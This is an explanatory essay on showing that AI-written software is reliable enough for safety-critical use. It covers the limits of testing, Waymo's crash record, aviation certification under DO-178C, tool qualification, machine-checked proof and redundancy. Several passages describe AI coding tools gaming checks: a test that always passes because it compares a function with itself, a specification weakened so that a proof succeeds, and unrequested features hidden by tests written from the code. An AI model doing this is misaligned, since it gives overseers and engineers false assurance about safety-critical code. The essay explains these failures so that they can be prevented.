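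A new AI-written program often has no users yet, so nobody knows what its inputs will look like. Its developers can guess, but the 95 per cent confidence does not cover the risk that they guessed wrong.

### What a change does to the record

A clean record applies only to the version of the program that produced it. An engineer who fixes a fault may introduce a worse one, and there is no limit to how much worse. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends the cautious rule of treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the time it has run without failures since then.

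In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Koopman (2025) similarly argues that every change to a driverless car's software or surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Software updates may come weekly.

Under the cautious rule, a pharmacy program that handles 2,000 orders a day and changes every week never builds up more than 14,000 clean orders. Even ten years without a wrong dose therefore can't establish a failure rate below about one in 4,700 orders. An app that 10 million people each use for an hour a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in 300 days, enough to meet aviation's limit if its makers changed nothing and heard about every failure.

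Restarting the record from zero after a change is often too strict. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on the help page, most of what people knew about the dose calculation is still true. How much of the record still applies depends on what the change could have affected, which is hard to judge in a program whose parts interact.

The history of earlier changes also helps in estimating the risk of a new one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68 per cent of merged AI-written changes needed a verified fix within a month. If the pharmacy program had a similar rate, a new change would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of needing a fix within a month, even if the program had run without failures until then. Most of those fixes would probably be minor, but a team that wants 99.9 per cent confidence cannot ignore them.

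### How far other evidence can shorten the test

The pessimistic results above apply to an observer who knows only the program's test record. Engineers usually know more. They may have a proof that part of the code meets its specification, or experience with similar programs.

Strong evidence of this kind can make a short test far more informative. Suppose an engineer has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that a program has no faults, and that if it has any, it fails once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that it is faultless rises to 99.4 per cent. An engineer who started at 50 per cent would reach only 95 per cent.

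Clean runs raise confidence substantially only if faults are easy to trigger. If a faulty version would fail only once in a million runs, the same 3,000 clean runs would raise the first engineer's confidence from 90 per cent to 90.03 per cent. So the test is good at ruling out common failures, but confidence that there are no rare ones has to come from other evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to show that software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. That person has to be almost fully convinced of the claim before the test begins. They doubt that engineers can often justify such a strong belief.

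A development method's past success is not enough evidence either. If all n of a method's products have succeeded, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. With AI coding tools, the method keeps changing, since a new model may write the next program.

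Proofs are a different kind of evidence, because they can support the claim that a program never departs from its specification. But a proof that the dose program correctly implements a specification written in kilograms would not help the ward with the old scale.

Testing combined with other evidence can show that software meets a less extreme target. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a main part with about 100,000 lines of code. It was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence from development, testing and code analysis supported only one failure in 1,000, and a reassessment of the plant's overall safety showed that this was enough. Engineers later ran statistical tests on the scale needed to support the original figure, which takes 46,000 demands without a failure for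 99 per cent confidence.

### The 2011 reassessment

Computers became much faster and cheaper over the next two decades. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now run very long tests on simulated hardware, so the number of tests needed had become less of an obstacle.

Faults in the test itself then matter more. A large automatic test needs software to feed in the inputs and a judge, called a test oracle, to decide whether each output is right. Either can be faulty. If the oracle detects only half of all wrong answers, 3,000 clean runs support a failure-rate limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. It is worse if the program and the oracle are based on the same misreading of the requirement. If there is a 2 per cent chance of this, no number of clean tests can raise anyone's confidence in the program above 98 per cent.

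Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. A protection program with a few lines of code is a very different case from a national air traffic control system. They were correcting a common reading of their 1993 paper, which people often cited as having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

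Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected still opposed using probabilities for design faults at all, because they thought it wasted effort and encouraged self-delusion. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend aviation's practice of approving software without measuring its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They wrote that arguments about which engineering practices are safer are really about how often the resulting systems will have accidents, which is a question about probability. They considered the calculation useful even if it showed little ground for confidence in a new flight control system.

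### What cheap computing changes

For some programs, cheap computing removes the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer could run the 4.61 million tests needed to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million in under eight minutes. The 4.61 billion tests needed to claim at most one in a billion would take just over five days.

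These are failures per use, which makes the task much easier than testing a flight controller for billions of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target failure rate falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set such programs aside because their subject was real-time control, but a lot of AI-written software, such as a program that prepares a monthly payroll, also runs infrequently.

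Testers can sometimes try every possible input to a small program. Ashmore calculated that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings, which makes about 134 million combinations. If the dose program accepts 2,000 weights and 500 drugs, it has only a million combinations, which the same computer could test in under two minutes.

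The dose program would pass all of those tests even though it reads weights in pounds as kilograms, because the judge would make the same mistake. Testing every input can therefore show only that the program matches the judge.

The judge used nearly all the computing time in Ashmore's tests. Without it, each core could run about a million tests a second. His judge was a formal specification that a computer could execute, and most programs don't have one. An AI can write a judge with little effort, but if the AI works from the same badly worded request that produced the program, the judge may repeat the program's mistake.

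Real-time software is harder to test. Ashmore thought that 4.61 million hours of testing stretched plausibility. Simulation could help in theory. If a simulator ran a control program 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers, it would cover 3 billion hours in 12.5 days. But it is difficult to build a simulator that contains the right storms, broken sensors and pilot errors in the right proportions, and running it for more hours would not test the program in situations the simulator leaves out.

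The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports rising demand among companies for simulators that stress-test AI-written applications against network problems, cyberattacks by rogue AIs and other disasters that people might not think to test for.

Stress tests are mainly useful for finding faults, since they deliberately include far more disasters than normal use. They can also help estimate a failure rate if testers know how common each disaster is in normal use. Suppose an application handles 3,000 simulated network outages without a failure. By the rule of three, it fails in fewer than one outage in 1,000. If outages affect one request in 10,000, outages cause fewer than one failure in 10 million requests. Ordinary testing would need 30 million requests without a failure to support the same limit.

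This shortcut works only if the simulated outages resemble real ones, and it covers only the causes somebody thought to simulate. Within those limits, it greatly reduces the testing needed. For programs that do short, separate jobs with easily checked answers, the 1993 results are therefore much less of a barrier than they were. They still apply in full when people cannot say what the program will encounter or cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

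### The miles that driverless cars need

The best-known attempts to show safety by accumulating experience come from driverless car companies. Their cars depend on trained models rather than AI-written code, but the same statistics apply.

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

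That figure holds only for a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the public started using them.

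The number of years depends heavily on fleet size. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the discussion to which Koopman contributed, asks why the calculation used only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. But those cars would already be in everyday use, so the public would be taking part in the test.

By June 2026, ten years after the RAND report, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

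| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The distance is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total up to March as more than 220 million miles, so the cars were adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, they would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

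The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference from human drivers is large. There were three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so even allowing for chance, the rate is probably no higher than about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the direction of these results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

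The measured reduction depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's later and larger dataset shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The IIHS researchers had to read crash reports and decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

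The comparison has limits. The human figures leave out motorways, and none of Waymo's main cities gets much snow. People don't report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The cars' software also changed repeatedly over those 271.3 million miles. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, only the far fewer miles since the latest change would count. The whole record is better evidence about Waymo's process for developing and releasing software than about the version on the road today.

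Still, Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, its crashes are hard to miss and must by law be reported, and it can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Almost no AI-written program has a record like this. Waymo gathered most of this evidence after it had begun carrying passengers, so it argues separately, before releasing each version, that its cars are "safe enough". It does this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results and analysis.

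## Certifying software whose failure rate cannot be measured

An airliner's flight control program, like each new version of Waymo's software, needs approval before it has a safety record. Testing cannot supply one, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure to support a claim that the program meets aviation's failure-rate limit. Regulators instead examine how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked the program.

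DO-178C sets out what aviation regulators expect of aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. The first edition came out in 1982 and the current one in 2012. Manufacturers may propose another method, but almost all follow DO-178C.

Regulators certify complete aircraft and engines rather than software alone, because many dangerous situations arise from interactions between systems. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) cites an incident in which an airliner retracted its slats, which add lift at low speed, during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlocked. Software that is safe in one aircraft may therefore be unsafe in another.

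### How DO-178C works

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The severity of that effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet. The counts below, from Rushby, are for DO-178B. Its successor, DO-178C, changed them slightly.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
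|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage rule |

An objective is a result the manufacturer has to achieve, mostly by a method it chooses. Many objectives concern traceability, meaning engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again.

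Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when the fuel in its two wing tanks is badly out of balance. A software requirement might be to compare the tanks once a second and turn on a warning light if they differ by more than 500 kilograms for five seconds. Engineers link this requirement to the code that does the comparison and to tests, such as a difference of 499 kilograms, a difference of 501, and a large difference that lasts only four seconds. These links let them find any requirement that has no test and any code that has no requirement.

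Tests must also cover abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data among the things engineers evaluate. For the fuel program, they would check what happens when one tank's sensor stops working or reports a negative quantity.

Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who wrote the code must check it, and Level A has the most of these. In the United States, much of the FAA's own oversight falls to engineers whom it approves but the manufacturer employs, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Rushby gives two reasons for this arrangement, that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider could and that the FAA can have more people checking.

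### The strictest coverage rule on a decision with three conditions

The Level A coverage rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the pharmacy program displays a dose only if a doctor has signed the order and either the weight is normal for the child's age or a pharmacist has confirmed it. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to satisfy the rule.

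| Test | Signed | Weight normal | Pharmacist confirmed | Dose displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the signature but have different outcomes, so the signature affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight, and tests 3 and 4 for the pharmacist's confirmation. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

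The Level B rule is much weaker because it requires only that the tests produce both outcomes. A tester could answer yes to all three conditions in one test and no to all three in another. A faulty program that checked only the signature would pass both tests. Under the Level A rule, test 3 would catch it, because the program would display a dose for an abnormal weight that nobody had confirmed.

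Even the four tests can miss a fault. If the programmer wrote "one or the other but not both" instead of "either", the program would pass all four but fail to display a dose when the weight was normal and a pharmacist had also confirmed it.

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, calls the rule extremely costly and says that studies had yet to show its benefits. Rushby points out that the rule has purposes besides thorough testing. Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Any code that no requirement calls for will show up as untested.

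This matters for AI-written code because an AI may add a feature nobody requested. But the check works only if the tests come from the requirements. If an AI reads the finished code and writes tests to exercise every line, coverage will reach 100 per cent and the check won't reveal the unrequested feature.

### Why the standard gives software no failure probability

The limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones, but Level A has only one more objective than Level B. Nobody calculated that the extra objective and more independent checking make software fail 100 times less often. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that engineers cannot use that level in a safety calculation as they would use a pump's failure rate.

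A manufacturer can estimate a pump's failure rate because pumps wear out and thousands of similar ones have already done so. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and each new program has its own. The standard concluded that none of the available methods for estimating how often such mistakes cause failures gave enough confidence at the required level.

The safety targets are about rates of failure, while the objectives are about correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should justify belief in a lower failure rate. One answer, developed by Bertolino, Littlewood and Strigini, is to ask how likely the program is to be perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety failure, however long people use it. This is stricter than meeting the written requirements, because the requirements may be wrong.

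A perfect program cannot fail, so the chance of a failure on any one use is at most the chance that the program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect version fails on that use. Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect and rely on testing to limit the chance that it fails, typically to one in 1,000. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. If regulators accepted that good development had cut the chance of imperfection to one in ten, about 460 tests without a failure would support the same limit.

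Aviation does not count testing as evidence of the failure rate, which amounts to assuming that an imperfect program will fail. All the assurance must then come from the development process, so the chance that a Level A program is imperfect would have to be about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that the chance is that low. From known incidents, he estimates that recent software may have failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If system testing had already limited an imperfect program's failures to one in 1,000 hours, that rate would imply a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000.

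His estimate is deliberately rough and mixes failures per use with failures per hour. It may also be too optimistic. If manufacturers had certified 1,000 Level A programs, a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection would imply an average of only 0.1 flawed programs among them. But Rushby lists several incidents that involved software, though some of that software may have been assigned a lower level.

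### Whether the process shows that software is dependable

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this kind of approval rests on insufficient evidence. Regulators set a failure rate too low for anyone to demonstrate, then accept evidence of careful work instead, although nobody has measured how much careful work lowers the rate. A manufacturer can meet every objective and still not know whether its program fails once in a billion hours or once in a million.

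The best reply is aviation's safety record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Before airlines installed an improved system that warns pilots of rising ground, about half of all aviation deaths came from crews flying working aircraft into terrain. The new system, which depends on software, largely ended such crashes.

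It is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to the standard. Rushby gives several other possible explanations:

- Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards.
- Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so a single set of rules suits most of them.
- A small number of companies write the software, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture.
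- Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem will go unnoticed between two systems.

He concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why. He was worried in 2011 because manufacturers were outsourcing software work to firms without a tradition of safety, and monitoring them less closely than before. Giving the work to an AI has a similar drawback, since much of what experienced engineers know about an aircraft is not in the written requirements the AI receives.

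The record also depends on what people count as a software error. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. In Jackson's simplified account, the software had to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, so that a pilot could not use it in the air. The aircraft slid on the wet runway without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust as specified. The code contained no mistake, but this was still a failure because the software did not serve the braking system's purpose of slowing the aircraft after landing.

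According to Rushby, incident reports and anecdotal evidence suggest that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. The two later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX also involved software that did what its designers had specified. The evidence is incomplete, because companies don't publish their internal records, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident. Still, it suggests that DO-178C's checks are very good at catching coding mistakes.

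This is fairly good news for AI-written code. If an AI drafts only the code, its mistakes go through the part of the process that has been best at catching them. An AI that also drafts the requirements is a much greater risk, because the requirements are where mistakes have got through.

### Direct evidence about each product

Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, rather than evidence that they followed good practices. Evidence of good practices would be enough if somebody had shown how much each one helps, but there is very little data on this. American regulators record every fatal car accident and how particular models fare in crashes, so researchers can link a design feature to a risk, but nobody keeps comparable records for software.

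Jackson wants a dependability case instead of a list of practices. A dependability case is an argument that the system has certain critical properties, with evidence for each step. An outsider should be able to check the argument with much less effort than it took to build. The argument should also have no hidden gaps, so developers must state any assumption they can't justify and say who is responsible for it.

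The critical properties should describe the world outside the computer. For a radiotherapy machine, the property is that no patient receives too much radiation. "The program calculates the beam settings correctly" is weaker, because a patient can still get an overdose if something goes wrong between the settings and the beam. For the pharmacy, a developer who had to show that no child receives more than the safe dose would have to ask where the weights come from, and someone might then find the ward with the old scale. At Warsaw, a requirement that the aircraft be on the ground might have led engineers to question whether turning wheels were a good test of that.

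A safety case can also be bad. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Rushby credits standards with recording much shared experience and setting a minimum that is hard to argue away, whereas the author of a one-off case may be persuasive and wrong. This danger grows when an AI can write a long, convincing argument in minutes.

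The two approaches overlap, since the tests DO-178C requires are direct evidence about the program. Direct evidence deserves more weight for AI-written software than it gets in aviation, because the method of writing the software changes with each new model. A test result or a proof is as good for AI-written code as for human-written code, as long as the test or the specification is right.

### Getting AI-written code onto an aircraft

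An EASA (2026) paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific described two routes for AI tools. If someone independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may not need approval. If safety depends on output that nobody checks, the manufacturer should qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that job. This matches long-standing practice for ordinary software tools.

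To see how verification works, suppose an AI writes the code for the fuel warning.

1. Engineers write and review the requirement before the AI starts.
2. The AI drafts the code, and the manufacturer records that an AI wrote it and that nobody has reviewed it yet.
3. A reviewer compares the draft with the requirement and the project's coding rules.
4. Engineers derive tests from the requirement, without using the draft as a guide.
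5. They run the tests on the compiled program and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised.
6. If some code remains unexercised, they add the missing test, correct the requirement or delete the code.

Software can do some of this work. For example, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) uses a static analysis tool to find where code from five AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, breaks MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems.

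An AI that writes software can be treated like a compiler, as an untrusted tool whose output people check. Compilers translate source code into instructions for the processor, and a faulty one could put a fault into every program it translates. Manufacturers still usually leave their compilers unqualified, which Rushby gives as one reason why DO-178B requires so much testing of the compiled program.

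Manufacturers can already use verification, but it limits how much time an AI can save. If writing code takes 10 per cent of a project's working hours, an AI that writes it instantly saves at most 10 per cent, because the checking still has to be done. Verification also requires the close human review that many software teams are giving up.

Manufacturers will want AI to help with the checking too, and this can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) describes an engineer who asks an AI to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The AI's test gets its "expected" answer by running the same function again, so it can never fail, even if every temperature is wrong.

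### What prevents manufacturers from qualifying a coding AI

Qualification would save much more, because the manufacturer could skip some of the checks. The rules are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. There are five tool qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. The level required depends on what the tool does and on the level of the aircraft software.

| What the tool does | Software level A | B | C | D |
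|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and the result justifies skipping some other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks the software, with no other work skipped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tools that write code must meet much stricter rules than tools that check it, because they can add faults as well as miss them. An AI that writes Level A software would need the strictest qualification.

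Seres said that qualification was "currently not feasible" for large language models. Seres's employer, Astra Labs, sells software for tracking and checking AI-written material, so it benefits if manufacturers choose verification, but the obstacles to qualification are real.

The manufacturer has to state what the tool should do and test whether it does. This is possible for a compiler, though laborious, because the programming language has a definition. But a coding AI accepts any request in ordinary English, and nobody can write down the correct output for every request.

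At the stricter levels, the manufacturer also needs evidence of how the tool's makers developed it, including links from the tool's requirements to its design. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and no engineer can link a particular number to a requirement. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that the usual methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. Even if such evidence existed, the AI company would have to hand it over, and much of the work might need repeating for each new model.

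Randomness, another obstacle people often mention, is easier to solve. A model can answer the same request differently each time, but according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news publication, a "frozen" model, which no longer learns, can always give the same output for the same input if it runs on suitable hardware. Consistent output would still not be enough for certification, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

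Testing the AI on a large sample of work would not be enough either. If it wrote 3,000 functions without a fault, the manufacturer could conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 of its functions are faulty. An aircraft program with 5,000 functions could still contain about five faulty ones. The manufacturer would also need a trustworthy way to judge all 3,000 functions in the sample.

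A more practical approach is to leave the AI unqualified and qualify the tools that check its work. A program that measures test coverage has a narrow, fixed job, so its makers can write requirements and tests for it.

### What regulators and industry have said

Regulators have said little about AI-written code specifically. Their clearest statement is EASA's two routes, which cover any AI tool an approved aviation company might use. EASA wants the scrutiny to match the risk, so an AI that formats a maintenance report would need far less than one that writes flight control code.

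The FAA's roadmap states that AI is a tool and that the people who design a system remain responsible for it. Under that principle, a manufacturer could not excuse a fault by saying that an AI had written the code. In November 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford said the agency was exploring several uses of AI, including certifying new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). If the FAA used AI this way, its staff, like a manufacturer's, would have to either check the AI's work or have good reason to trust it.

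Developers are already building such tools. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September.

The first rules written for AI tools may come from outside aviation. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using the Linux operating system where safety matters, list an international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard was still a draft in June.

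### Trained models inside aircraft

Most of the news about certifying AI in aviation is about neural networks that run during the flight, which pose a different problem from code written by an AI. The fuel warning is ordinary code that an engineer can read, and the AI has no further part in it once it is finished. A neural network trained to find the runway in a camera image has no line of code that describes what a runway looks like, so there is nothing to trace to a requirement.

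A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE has worked on this since 2019. Its planned standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft limited to models that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service. The draft also excludes uses above Level C, where a failure might be hazardous or catastrophic.

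The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A later edition is to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

EASA's legal rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest technical guidance in June, extending it to advanced automation that may operate with no human present.

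*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) goes beyond Level C, using structured arguments to assess a trained model for a Level A task. This is close to Jackson's approach, and it shows why he thought a fixed list of practices could hold back new technology. Unlike a trained model, ordinary code written by an AI already has a clear path to Level A through verification.

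### Machine-checked proof

Another advantage of ordinary code is that engineers can sometimes prove what it does for every input, whereas a test covers only one input at a time.

Suppose the specification requires that the displayed dose never exceed the drug's maximum for any weight from 1 to 150 kilograms. The program multiplies the weight by a rate and displays the result or the maximum, whichever is smaller. A tool called a prover turns the code and the specification into the logical statement that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the second. This is true for all numbers, so no weight in the range can produce a displayed dose above the maximum.

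Loops are harder to verify because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The proof requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If a program adds up the doses a child has had today, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the doses read so far. Once the loop has read every dose, the total is therefore correct.

Engineers usually have to supply invariants and other annotations themselves, which has made proof laborious. For example, the proof of seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years and was completed in 2009.

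AI is well suited to this work because the prover catches its mistakes. If an AI suggests a false invariant, the proof fails and the AI can try again. The manufacturer needs to trust the prover but not the AI, as long as the AI cannot add assumptions that the prover accepts without proof. A supplement to DO-178C lets proofs replace some testing if the method is sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but never misses an error of the kind it checks for.

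Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, tested the idea on SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. They removed annotations from existing programs and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to restore them. It produced correct annotations in 50.7 per cent of cases. The programs were already written, so the task was easier than writing both the code and its proof from scratch.

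That result is now mainly of historical interest, because AI models have become far better at machine-checked proof since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Researchers are also extending the work to programming languages that are harder to reason about. *AutoFraming* (2026) uses language models to write one kind of annotation needed for proofs about C programs, a description of which parts of memory a piece of code may change. The effort of writing proofs is therefore becoming a weaker reason to do without them.

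Getting the specification right is a harder problem. A program that always displays a dose of zero satisfies the rule that no dose may exceed the maximum, and a prover will accept it. If an AI writes both the specification and the code, it can make a difficult proof succeed by weakening the specification. People should therefore write or closely review the specification, and the AI should not be able to change it afterwards. This is much less work than reviewing the code if the specification is short, as it often is for a single safety property. But a specification of everything a program should do can be as long and as faulty as the program.

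A proof would not have prevented the accident at Warsaw, since the software already met its requirement. Rushby thinks engineers should apply formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, to the requirements themselves. The avionics company Rockwell Collins reported that automatic checks of this kind were useful. These checks can show that two requirements conflict or that a combination of events leads to a dangerous state, but only if somebody has included the right events, such as a wet runway.

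Rushby also suggests using a monitor, a separate program that checks for breaches of a safety requirement while the main program runs. If it detects one, it raises an alarm and other systems ignore the main program's output. Because a monitor can be very simple, engineers have a fair chance of getting it completely right. If the main program fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance of an undetected failure on any use is at most one in 10 million.

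## Whether independent checks fail independently

A monitor helps because an error gets through only when two unlikely failures happen at once. Aircraft designers have long used this idea to get very low failure rates from ordinary parts.

Suppose a control system has two channels, each able to do the whole job and each failing about once in 100,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the other no more likely to fail, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. This is a tenth of aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, and calculating it doesn't require a billion hours of testing. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, notes that engineers value redundancy both for the safety it adds and because it lets them calculate levels of reliability that no laboratory test could show.

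The calculation assumes that both channels are working at the start of the hour. If one is an idle backup that mechanics test only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of losing both channels then rises to about one in 20 million per hour.

### What a small shared cause does

Now suppose one failure in 100 has a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a flood in the bay that holds them all.

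| Channels | Hours between total failures if all failures are independent | Hours between total failures if 1 per cent are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 billion | About 10 million |
| Three | A million billion | About 10 million |

With two channels, the shared cause accounts for 99.9 per cent of the cases in which both fail, so adding a third channel makes almost no difference. To keep failures of both channels to one in a billion hours, no more than about one channel failure in 10,000 could come from the shared cause.

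Testing would probably not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli point out that someone could test separately written programs with these failure rates for 100 years without seeing two fail together. The chance of seeing even one such failure in that time is about 8 per cent. An engineer who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would think the pair about 1,000 times more reliable than it was.

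On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because volcanic ash had clogged them. The engines restarted after the aircraft had glided out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. According to Downer, a 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The industry had considered engines breaking down separately but had not considered that ash could stop all four.

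### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Copies of one program share all its faults, so engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions. In N-version programming, a computer runs several versions on the same input and uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, the computer can detect a disagreement but can't settle it by majority. The Airbus A310 has two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The crew can then continue safely using backup procedures.

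In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. The researchers compared every result with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

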